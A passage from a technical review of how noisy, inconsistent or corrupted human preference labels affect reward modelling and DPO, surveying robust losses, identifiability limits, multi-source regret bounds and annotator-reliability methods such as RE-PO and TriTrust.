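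The 15-point threshold is also a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues replaced it with a multiple of each annotator's own standard deviation, on a wider set of PluriHarms pairs. With a cutoff of one standard deviation, 31% of pairs counted as inconsistent, and with a cutoff of two, 15% did. Some inconsistency remains under every definition, but the amount depends heavily on which one is used.

The most alarming figure is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix supports a smaller number. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether its harm score exceeded 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears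 to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Li, Mire and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose majorities change easily, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change after removing a random half of the annotators.

The measure of inconsistency here is also open to question. It now divides the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread expected from a random selection of that person's ratings, instead of comparing similar prompts. An annotator who carefully separates mild from serious requests on a theme would therefore seem less consistent than one who rates them all 90. This could partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that unstable annotators are more permissive.

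No one trained a reward model on the filtered data, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve one. In addition, both datasets contain scores, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers. A person who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the alternative both times.

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. That rate would result if everyone picked their preferred side 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but also if 64% of the choices were coin flips and the rest were perfectly stable. Repeating each comparison only once therefore can't show whether people had weak preferences throughout or firm preferences on some pairs and none on others.

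### Could a better noise model absorb the problem?

One reply is that existing statistical models can handle unstable answers. They can include a reliability for each annotator and an effect for each item, and they can treat someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that a single noise model would treat answers that contain no information about values the same way as answers that depend on the wording, although the two need different remedies.

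The reply works well for answers that are pure guesses. If 30% of all choices were coin flips, they would have the same effect as a 15% flip rate. That would probably do modest harm, and less if the guesses were mostly about greetings. The reply is weaker when unstable answers lean the same way, such as towards the option that the wording or order makes more prominent. A model would then need to include the wording and order to separate their effect from that of the content. Most preference datasets don't allow this, because no annotator sees the same pair twice.

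Another reply, which Ghafouri and colleagues also accept, is that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and were unanimous on 58%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed more on law and science than on art and daily life. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, choices marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one response was "much better". A developer who did the same would lose most of the evidence on contested questions, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

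Li, Mire and colleagues read the disagreement in PluriHarms as a sign of different values, while Ghafouri and colleagues see instability in the same ratings. The data don't settle which reading is right, because annotators' measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits. The rest could come from unmeasured differences between annotators or from judgments that would change on another day. Repeating a small share of items would help distinguish these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this would add 5 to 10% to the cost of annotation.

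When annotators may lack a stable preference, "label error" covers three different things. An annotator who misreads a response makes an ordinary error, which a more careful annotator could correct. A constructed preference may accurately record a judgment in one context but predict judgments in other contexts poorly, so the mistake lies in generalising from it. With a non-attitude, the annotator has no true preference for the label to match or reverse, so neither label is right and the flip rate is undefined.

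## What can be proved when errors are not random flips

Even when every pair has a true preference, the labels don't reveal how often they depart from it. Suppose that 60% of a very large number of labels favour output A. If a share p of annotators truly prefer A and the flip rate is ε, then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.6.

If 60% of labels favor A over B, the true share could be 60% with no errors, 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%, or 20% with a flip rate of 67%. More labels make the 60% more precise but can't show which of these explanations is correct. If developers assume that the flip rate is below one half, they can conclude that A is better, but the reward gap could be any value from 0.41 upwards. A loss such as rDPO avoids this problem by assuming that the flip rate ε is known and equal for every pair. Guarantees for other kinds of error need other assumptions.

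### What labels reveal on their own

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a more general version of this result. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a label are

η + β × (true reward gap),

where β is the attention that annotators pay to the difference that matters, and η is a pull towards one output for some other reason, such as its format. Both can vary from pair to pair. For any reward function at all, including the true one turned upside down, there are values of η that reproduce the labels exactly. A larger reward model can't get around this. An even vote may therefore mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few annotators notice.

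Comparisons among three or more outputs allow a partial check, as the earlier example of random flips showed. Xing proves that a single set of scores can reproduce the votes if and only if the log-odds around every cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add up to zero. Votes from Chatbot Arena fail this test by more than sampling noise can explain. Failing doesn't identify the cause, since uneven attention or users with different tastes can also make the sums nonzero. Votes biased by a bonus for long answers would still pass, because the bonus only changes each answer's score.

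Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference. A 60% vote for A could come from undecided annotators who each choose A 60% of the time, or from a group in which 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. In both cases, two different annotators would disagree 48% of the time. Developers can tell the cases apart by asking the same people twice, because undecided annotators would contradict themselves 48% of the time and firm ones never would. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose.

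Repeating a question works only if annotators don't answer from memory the second time. Repetition also can't distinguish a stable preference from a stable bias, because someone who mistakes length for quality will make the same choice twice.

The result is more hopeful in ordinary classification, where *InstanT* (2023) shows that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's own error rates. Those labels all depend on one hidden correct class. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each annotator judges separately, so a third vote on the same pair only makes the estimate more precise.

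### A few bad labels in a large dataset

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a few depart from it in arbitrary ways. Their method, R³M, gives each pair its own correction δ, so that the recorded label has probability σ(h + δ), where h is the fitted gap between the recorded winner and loser. It fits the reward and the corrections together, with a penalty of λ|δ| on each pair to keep most corrections at zero. The best correction for a given h is

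δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − h, 0).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is 2.2. A pair with a fitted gap of 3 gets no correction, while a pair with a gap of −1 gets a correction of 3.2, which lifts it to the threshold. Every corrected pair then pulls on the reward with a force of exactly λ. R³M therefore caps each label's pull at λ and leaves weaker pulls the same as in the ordinary loss.

The guarantee covers a finite list of prompts and outputs. With s bad labels among n, and k combinations of prompt and output, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most a constant times

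s/n + k/n.

The k/n part would remain even with clean labels. The s/n part vanishes only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If annotators keep making mistakes at the same rate, the bound stops improving. Its constants are large. With 1% of labels bad, the bound on the squared error is at least 2.56, which allows a typical error of 1.6 in a reward gap. As *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) points out, the theorem gives no guarantee for the final policy.

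The theorem for R³M sets the penalty to 1/n in a formula that averages the log-likelihood over n pairs, which is the same as λ = 1 in the formula for a single pair. At this setting, a nonzero correction always increases the penalty by more than it increases the log-likelihood, so every correction is zero. The bound therefore also holds for the ordinary loss and doesn't show that R³M can find the bad labels.

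In their experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tuned the penalty so that the corrections had an effect. With Claude 3 Sonnet as judge, R³M raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It corrected 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These gains are evidence that the cap is useful in practice, but testing the assumption that the share of bad labels shrinks as a dataset grows would require comparing datasets of different sizes.

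### A fixed share of arbitrary errors

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows the share of bad records to stay constant. An attacker inspects the dataset and changes the labels, outputs or both in up to a share ε of it. The attacker stands in for any kind of error, including systematic bias, as long as it affects few enough labels. In the earlier example of the false belief, the bias changed only six votes in a hundred.

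The method requires ε or an upper limit on it. It looks for the reward that best fits a share 1 − ε of the labels by repeatedly dropping the labels that fit worst and refitting. When the data cover some kinds of output poorly, it also keeps a set of other rewards that fit nearly as well, and chooses a policy that performs well even under the least favourable of them.

For most of their results, Mandal and colleagues can write the bound on the policy's loss of true reward as

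g(ε) + c/√N,

where N is the number of comparisons. More data shrinks the second term but leaves g(ε) untouched. The size of g(ε) depends on how well the data cover the features of the outputs. The table shows how the bound on this permanent error changes when developers reduce the share of bad records from 10% to 1%.

| What the data must cover | Permanent error grows like | Reduction from 10% to 1% bad records |
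|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 5.3 times |
| The average features of the target policy | √ε | 3.2 times |
| The directions in which the target policy differs from the data | ε^(1/4) | 1.8 times |

With the weakest bound, removing nine tenths of the bad records lowers the upper limit on the error by less than half. The true error may be smaller than these bounds.

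The bounds are also more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size. For a single response described by 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in some Llama models, the √ε bound is about 26,000 with 1% of records corrupted and the other constants left out. Under the same assumptions about the size of rewards, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than 128. The theory also requires rewards that are linear in fixed features, and Mandal and colleagues leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

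*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies two-class labels whose errors can depend on both the item and its true class. It proves that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it has. Ordinary training on the noisy labels already reaches that level, up to a constant factor.

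Suppose that questions about drug doses make up 10% of a dataset, and that their labels are either all correct or all wrong. The dataset looks the same in both cases. Whatever a method learns about drug doses, it will be wrong on at least half of those questions in one of the two cases. No method can therefore guarantee an overall error rate below 5% without clean labels or some other knowledge of the errors.

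### Losses that ignore blatant errors

The cap in R³M limits how much a wrong label can affect training. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) add a stricter requirement, that a blatantly wrong label should have no effect. They start with the influence function, a standard tool of robust statistics, which measures how far a model's parameters move when a tiny share of flipped labels is added to clean training data, relative to the size of that share. A loss is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the true reward of the wrongly rejected output grows without limit.

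In ordinary DPO, by contrast, the force σ(−h) is greatest for the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. Conservative DPO and rDPO only shift this force by a constant. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that neither of them is redescending, nor are IPO and Dr. DPO, a variant designed for shifts in the data.

The paper's proposed loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence by σ(h)^γ, where σ(h) is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The table compares the resulting force with those of the other losses, using λ = 0.3 for R³M and γ = 2 for Hölder-DPO.

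| Fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner | DPO | R³M | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.300 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.300 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

A wrong label at a gap of −3 has almost no influence under Hölder-DPO. The exact likelihood loss that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026 is also redescending if the assumed flip rate is above zero.

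The "provably robust" guarantee rests on the influence function, which describes only the effect of adding the first few bad labels to a model that is already right and ignores effects of order ε². If a shared bias has shaped the model from the start, the model will agree with the biased labels, so the loss won't reduce their influence. It will instead reduce the influence of correct labels that contradict the model's bias.

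With γ = 2, the default in the experiments, the loss that Fujisawa and colleagues minimise in practice also discards the strength of preferences. For one pair it is

2σ(h)³ − 3σ(h)²,

and the losses for the two possible labels always add up to −1. If a share p of votes favours A, the average loss is therefore 2p − 1 times the loss for A, plus a constant. For any p above one half, the minimum lies at an infinite gap, whether A has 60% of the votes or 99%. Random flips below one half leave that minimum where it is, which helps to explain the robustness, but the loss recovers only the ranking of the outputs.

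Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped labels without any clean data, but this requires the further assumption that the true model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for pairs with a large gap. At a gap of 3, the true model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.05, which is squared to 0.002 when γ = 2. At a gap of 0.2, the probability is 0.45, which is squared to 0.20. The assumption therefore excludes errors on close pairs, where annotators are most likely to make them.

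The estimate can be well above zero even when no label is wrong. Suppose that half the pairs are exact ties, the rest have an obvious winner, and the model's probabilities are all correct. With γ = 2, the formula then gives a flip rate of 17%, because it treats uncertainty as label error. The estimate also depends on γ. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it ranged from 24% with γ = 2 to 44% with γ = 8. An estimate from a real dataset, where the true rate is unknown, is hard to interpret without a separate check on the close pairs.

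### Flip rates that differ from pair to pair

Errors on particular pairs can do damage even when they never reverse a majority. Xing gives an example with three outputs that uneven flip rates can reproduce. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0, and annotators flip 37% of comparisons between A and B, 40% between A and C, and none between B and C. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with either rival, and B wins 88% of its comparisons with C.

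The majority is correct for every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first. As in the example of the students' votes, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins, and B's total of 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 exceeds A's 1.20. Random flips at one common rate could not have caused this reversal.

Xu and colleagues, who estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, prove two results about training on the exact likelihood of the recorded label. If developers know the flip rate of every pair, and none is one half, the loss has the same optimum as training on clean labels. If developers instead know the true preferences, the part of the model that predicts flip rates converges quickly to the true rates.

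Each theorem assumes we already know what the other shows how to estimate. Neither shows that a method can learn both without knowing either in advance, and in general the likelihood isn't enough to determine them. Replacing every p with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of each recorded label unchanged, so a model with all its preferences reversed can fit the data equally well.

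In practice, the starting point breaks the tie. Xu and colleagues first use what the language model has already learned to fit the flip rates, then alternate between updating the model and updating the rates. On a cleaned version of the Anthropic dialogues with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it. The warm-up can help only if the model starts out mostly right.

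The method also can't model errors that favour one kind of answer. It predicts the flip rate from features such as the two answers' average length and how much their lengths differ, but not from which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not that those mistakes favour the longer answer. Capturing that bias would require a flip rate that is low when the better answer is longer and high when it is shorter.

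Within these limits, the gains can be large. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B trained with the method reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. But the researchers chose the flips using a logistic function of the same kinds of features that their method uses, flipping every pair that scored above a threshold. They made the test somewhat harder by giving the method only the length features. Without added flips, the method's accuracy was still about five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better (66.9% compared with 67.0%). The method is good at finding errors that follow a rule of the expected form, but the experiment doesn't establish that human errors follow such a rule.

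### Training for a limited number of steps

The guarantees so far apply to the best solution to a training problem. Developers seldom reach that solution because they usually stop training early to avoid overfitting. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a model early in training, while its loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Their results cover DPO, IPO and similar losses with no correction for noise.

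The model has to choose between two fixed answers to each prompt. Prompts that call for one answer form a cluster in the model's internal representation, and prompts that call for the other form a second cluster. Two quantities describe the data: the angle between the centres of the clusters, and a concentration γ that measures how tightly the prompts gather around each centre. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in Hölder-DPO.)

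If the angle is large enough and the flip rate stays below

½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

for some constant C, then with high probability the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most of order

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of dimensions. The error bound doesn't contain the flip rate at all. Noise matters only through the threshold, which moves towards one half as the number of labels N grows. If C were 1 and γ were 1, the model could tolerate a flip rate of 25% with 1,000 labels and 41% with 10,000.

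In 512 dimensions, raising the concentration γ from ¼ to ½ shrinks the exponential from 0.06 to 0.00004. The number of labels required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving γ therefore quadruples that number, and a flip rate of 40% multiplies it by 25 compared with no flips, the same factor as in the bound for rDPO. As the flip rate approaches one half, the error rises almost linearly towards one half.

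This result is the most direct theoretical support for the view that ordinary noise does little harm, and it indicates when that view should fail. Im and Li tested the prediction on sets of statements that express a particular attitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the centres of the two clusters were 18.3 apart for statements about acausal trades and 5.1 for statements about removing safety precautions. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the acausal-trade statements. The instruction-trained version of the model separated both sets more widely and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust.

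The theorem covers random flips, and a related version covers votes that become more random as the reward gap shrinks. Im and Li remark that if each example had its own flip rate, the average rate could replace ε. That substitution is safe only if the flip rates are unrelated to where the examples lie in the clusters. Otherwise, flips can move the boundary between the clusters in a consistent direction, which is how a minority of errors can lead DPO to the wrong answer, as Luo and colleagues noted. The theorem's setting is also far simpler than comparing two long answers, and its error measure ignores the size of the reward gaps.

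Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and choosing a noise-resistant loss if it is small, but the measurement itself uses the labels. If the two clusters are equally large, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels mixes them and multiplies the distance between their measured centres by 1 − 2ε. With a flip rate of 30%, a true distance of 18.3 would be measured as 7.3. Developers who see a small distance can't tell whether the prompts are hard to separate or the labels are bad.

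The table sets out what each guarantee requires, and how far developers could check the assumption with nothing but the labels and the outputs.

| Assumption about errors | What follows | Can labels alone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| One known flip rate below one half (rDPO) | The optimum is the same as with clean labels | Partly. Cycles among three or more outputs can contradict it |
| Bad labels grow more slowly than the dataset (Bukharin and colleagues) | Reward error shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than with clean labels unless bad labels are very few | No |
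| At most a known share of records is bad, in any way (Mandal and colleagues) | Policy error shrinks to a level that depends on that share | No, though developers can examine coverage |
| Errors depend on the item and its true class, with no other restriction (Im and Grigas) | An error proportional to the average noise rate remains | No, because the average rate is unknown |
| The true model gives flipped labels almost no probability (Fujisawa and colleagues) | Blatant errors lose their influence, and the flip rate can be estimated | No, because it refers to the true model |
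| Flip rates depend on known features and not on which answer is better (Xu and colleagues) | The optimum is the same as with clean labels if the rates are known | No. Reversed preferences can fit equally well |
| Random flips and well separated clusters of prompts (Im and Li) | Few ranking errors early in training, up to a threshold flip rate | Partly. Flips make the clusters look closer together |

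## Whether more sources of labels cancel each other's errors

The guarantees for imperfect labels mostly assume that the labels come from a single source. Most projects can get labels for the same pair from several sources, such as annotators, experts and language models acting as judges. Averaging these labels reduces errors that differ from source to source, but not errors the sources share.

### A budget for imperfect sources

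Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much extra sources can help a learner that collects labels while it trains. Training runs for K rounds. In each round, the current policy produces one output, a fixed reference policy produces another, and M sources each label the pair. An ideal judge would choose the policy's output with a probability p* that depends on the true reward gap. Source m chooses it with probability pₘ. Added up over all K rounds, the differences may come to at most ω for any source:

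Σ |pₘ − p*| ≤ ω.

Because there is only one ideal judge, a source with different but legitimate tastes also counts as imperfect.

The measure of success is regret. In each round, it is the best policy's chance of beating the reference minus the current policy's chance, and the total adds these shortfalls over all rounds. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is an average shortfall of one percentage point. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most

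√(K/M) + ω,

and that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The table shows both bounds for K = 10,000 and ω = 50.

| Sources (M) | Statistical term √(K/M) | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 50 |

Four sources halve the statistical term, which then equals ω. Further sources bring the upper bound closer to 50 but do not reduce the lower bound. An ω of 50 over 10,000 rounds allows an average deviation of only half a percentage point.

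The statistical term comes from the number of labels needed to tell two similar policies apart. If their chances of winning differ by Δ, a learner needs roughly 1/Δ² labels. With one source and 10,000 rounds, it cannot reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, and choosing the worse policy in every round means 100 fewer wins on average. Four sources supply 40,000 labels, enough to detect differences down to half a point.

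A simple example proves the floor at ω. Suppose one of two answers beats the reference 50.5% of the time and the other 50%, but every source labels by flipping a fair coin. The sources deviate from the ideal by 0.005 in each round in which the learner picks the better answer, so over 10,000 rounds the total deviation is at most 50. However many sources there are, their labels contain no information about which answer is better, so on average the learner picks the worse one in half the rounds and loses 25, which is ω up to a constant factor.

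### Why plain pooling can cost far more

A learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. For one common type of algorithm, Shi and colleagues give a worst case in which regret grows like ω√K. In the example, ω√K is 50 × 100 = 5,000, half the largest possible regret.

The algorithm fits a reward by least squares and then favours outputs that might still turn out to be very good. Early in training, it has few labels for some kinds of output, so a small deviation in those labels can shift the fitted reward a long way. Its error margins allow for random noise but not for bias, so it may wrongly rule out the best policy and stop collecting the labels that would correct the mistake. One unit of deviation can therefore set training back by many rounds.

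The remedy is to give less weight to rounds in which the learner is uncertain. Before each fit, the algorithm measures how much the still-plausible reward models differ on a pair, relative to how well earlier pairs constrain them, and gives the round a low weight if they differ a great deal. The learner then needs more than a few labels on an unfamiliar kind of output to settle its reward. This limits how far each unit of deviation can move the estimate, so the total damage is proportional to ω instead of ω√K.

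*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced this weighting for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. Earlier methods needed impractical computation or strong assumptions, or their regret was multiplied by the amount of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extended the idea to nonlinear rewards. In the version for several sources, all M labels in a round share one weight, so the method protects against influential rounds but does not identify unreliable sources.

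### How quickly the budget runs out

The simple formula leaves out d, the number of features that determine the reward. For a linear reward, d multiplies both terms. With 200 features and ω = 50, the second term alone is 10,000, so the bound is no better than knowing that regret cannot exceed the number of rounds. Some of this dependence on d is unavoidable. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) proves that, with a single source and C corrupted comparisons, any algorithm can incur regret of order dC.

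A constant bias is worse still. If every source is off by half a percentage point in every round, ω grows from 50 after 10,000 rounds to 5,000 after a million, while the statistical term with one source grows only from 100 to 1,000. The bound therefore doesn't force the average loss per round towards zero, and with 200 features it is vacuous at any K. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the average deviation must shrink towards zero for the policy to approach the best one.

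This condition excludes the biases developers worry about most. The budget has to hold whatever pairs the learner generates, so a fixed bias on even one kind of pair eventually exceeds it if the learner keeps producing that kind. Shi and colleagues give annotators who disagree about verbosity as an example of imperfect sources, but a lasting preference for long answers makes ω grow in proportion to K. The budget better fits sources that improve. For example, annotators who are off by five percentage points for their first 1,000 rounds and accurate afterwards would use exactly 50 of the budget.

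Developers must also supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value exceeds it. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default. When K is 10,000, this is 50 with four sources and 10 with a hundred, so a developer who adds sources and keeps the default assumes that each one is more accurate. When the learner must also learn how its environment responds to its actions, as a robot does, the regret bound has another term that extra labels on the same pair do not reduce.

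### When sources make the same mistakes

The factor 1/M also requires the sources to label independently once the pair is fixed. If the random parts of their labels have a correlation of ρ, the average of M labels is only as precise as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand sources are worth fewer than ten.

Measured correlations between language models are much higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which by the formula makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Half of these unanimous mistakes wrongly gave the label "contradiction", which was the right answer for only about a sixth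 of all items.

The statistical term in the earlier example would be 33 with nine independent sources. With 2.18 it is 68, and even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would lower it only to 63, which is still above the floor of 50.

The formula may still be too optimistic, because it treats shared errors as noise that averages out over many pairs. Judges can also err together because certain items mislead all of them. Their labels may then be independent for any given item but share a bias, which belongs in ω and which adding judges does not reduce. The experiment used a classification task, so the correlation may differ for preference labels. Human annotators may also share fewer errors than language models.

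### Working out whom to trust

If sources differ in quality, developers can do better than giving each one an equal vote. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate annotators' error rates from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers.

Suppose three annotators label the same pairs, and annotator i is right with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

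2a₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

Say that annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

(2q₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64,

so 2q₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first annotator is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% and 60% for the other two.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 40%. Reversing every correct answer gives these accuracies and leaves the agreement rates exactly the same, so agreement alone cannot show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong.

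Correlated errors can also make the calculation rank annotators in the wrong order. If annotators 2 and 3 share some mistakes, they might agree on 62% of pairs instead of 56%. The calculation then gives accuracies of 78%, 92% and 64% for annotators 1, 2 and 3, which puts annotator 1 second even though they are the best of the three.

Dawid and Skene's procedure handles larger crowds with expectation-maximisation, which here alternates between two estimates. It uses the annotators' current estimated reliabilities to estimate which labels are probably right, then uses the results to update each annotator's reliability, and repeats.

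*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies the idea to language models. It uses the model being trained as part of the judgment, so annotators do not have to label the same pairs. P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. Each training step has three parts.

1. The confidence that the label is right is w = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η)).
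2. The model trains on both possible labels, with weight w on the recorded one and 1 − w on its reverse.
3. The annotator's reliability moves towards the average confidence in their labels.

The net push towards the recorded label is w − P, compared with 1 − P in plain DPO. The table compares labels from a reliable annotator and a less reliable one.

| Model's probability P | DPO push | Confidence, η = 0.9 | Push, η = 0.9 | Confidence, η = 0.6 | Push, η = 0.6 |
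|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Whenever η is above one half, w is larger than P, so a label with very low confidence only loses its influence. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' description of such a label as reversing the direction of training. For DPO, the method maximises the same likelihood as the 2026 loss of Wang and colleagues, except that it estimates a separate flip rate for each annotator.

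### What RE-PO's results show about sources

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point, provided that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. The assumption matters because a model with every preference reversed would give an annotator who is right 90% of the time a reliability of 10%. In practice, they start from a language model with reasonable preferences and warn that the method might fail with a badly misaligned one. A shared bias causes a milder version of the same problem. If most annotators favour long answers and the model learns to favour them too, the method will underestimate the reliability of annotators who don't share the bias.

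In the main experiments, the preference data did not identify annotators, so the method treated all labels as coming from one source. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight combinations of two models and four training losses. With DPO, Mistral-7B went from 28.5% to 35.5% and Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. These results support estimating a flip rate, but they don't test whether the method can tell sources apart.

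MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators, is a better test. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and gains were similar with a second judge model. Most annotators ended up with a reliability close to 1, but a minority had much lower values. However, Cao and colleagues report no run on this dataset that used the same reliability for every annotator, so some or all of the gain could come from softening every label. The annotators with low values may also just have unusual tastes, since Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in MultiPref to things like length and unclear prompts.

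The clearest evidence on reliability comes from a controlled test with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Cao and colleagues gave two simulated annotators copies of the same dataset and randomly flipped a growing share of one annotator's labels. The estimated reliability of that annotator fell as the labels became less reliable, while the estimate for the other stayed steady. However, the method assumes this kind of random error, and the two annotators shared no bias beyond any in the original data.

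The method is also sensitive to its settings. The 35.5% for Mistral-7B came from setting the initial reliability to 0.9, and values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%. The starting value would matter much less if the convergence theorem described practice well. In the separate tests by Cho and colleagues, RE-PO did no better than plain DPO.

### Reading some sources in reverse

An annotator who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, once developers know which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method called TriTrust. Each source k has a trust weight α, and the chance that it prefers A to B is

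σ(αₖ · (r(A) − r(B))).

A source with a positive weight tends to prefer the option with the higher reward. If the weight is zero, the source's labels are random and have no effect on training. If the weight is negative, each label is counted as a preference for the other option. Unlike a fixed flip rate, a small positive weight makes errors most common on pairs with similar rewards.

Because the method learns the weights and the reward together, it has the same ambiguity as before. Changing the sign of the reward and of every weight leaves all the probabilities the same, but a policy trained on the reversed reward would be optimized for the worst outcomes. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the sources' comparisons overlap enough, this sign is the only ambiguity that matters once the method fixes the scale of the weights.

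The starting point determines which of the two solutions training finds. TriTrust begins with equal trust in every source and a reward of zero for every output. The first step therefore counts all sources equally and moves the reward in the direction that most of the informative labels favour. Sources that agree with this direction gain trust and push the reward further that way, while the weights of sources that disagree fall and eventually turn negative. If the reward instead started out large and random, trust would go to whichever sources happened to agree with it.

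Hosseini and colleagues tested the explanation with four simulated sources that each labelled 256 separate pairs. Over 200 runs, they counted how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Sources | Start from zero reward | Start from large random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

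With three reliable sources and one reversed source, the average weights were 0.84 for the reliable sources and −0.84 for the reversed one. The last row shows that when most of the informative sources are wrong, the method consistently learns the wrong reward. A second experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and guessing sources in a group of ten. TriTrust found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered reversed ones, and did no better than chance when their numbers were equal. Guessing sources had little effect, so reliable sources did not need to be a majority of all ten.

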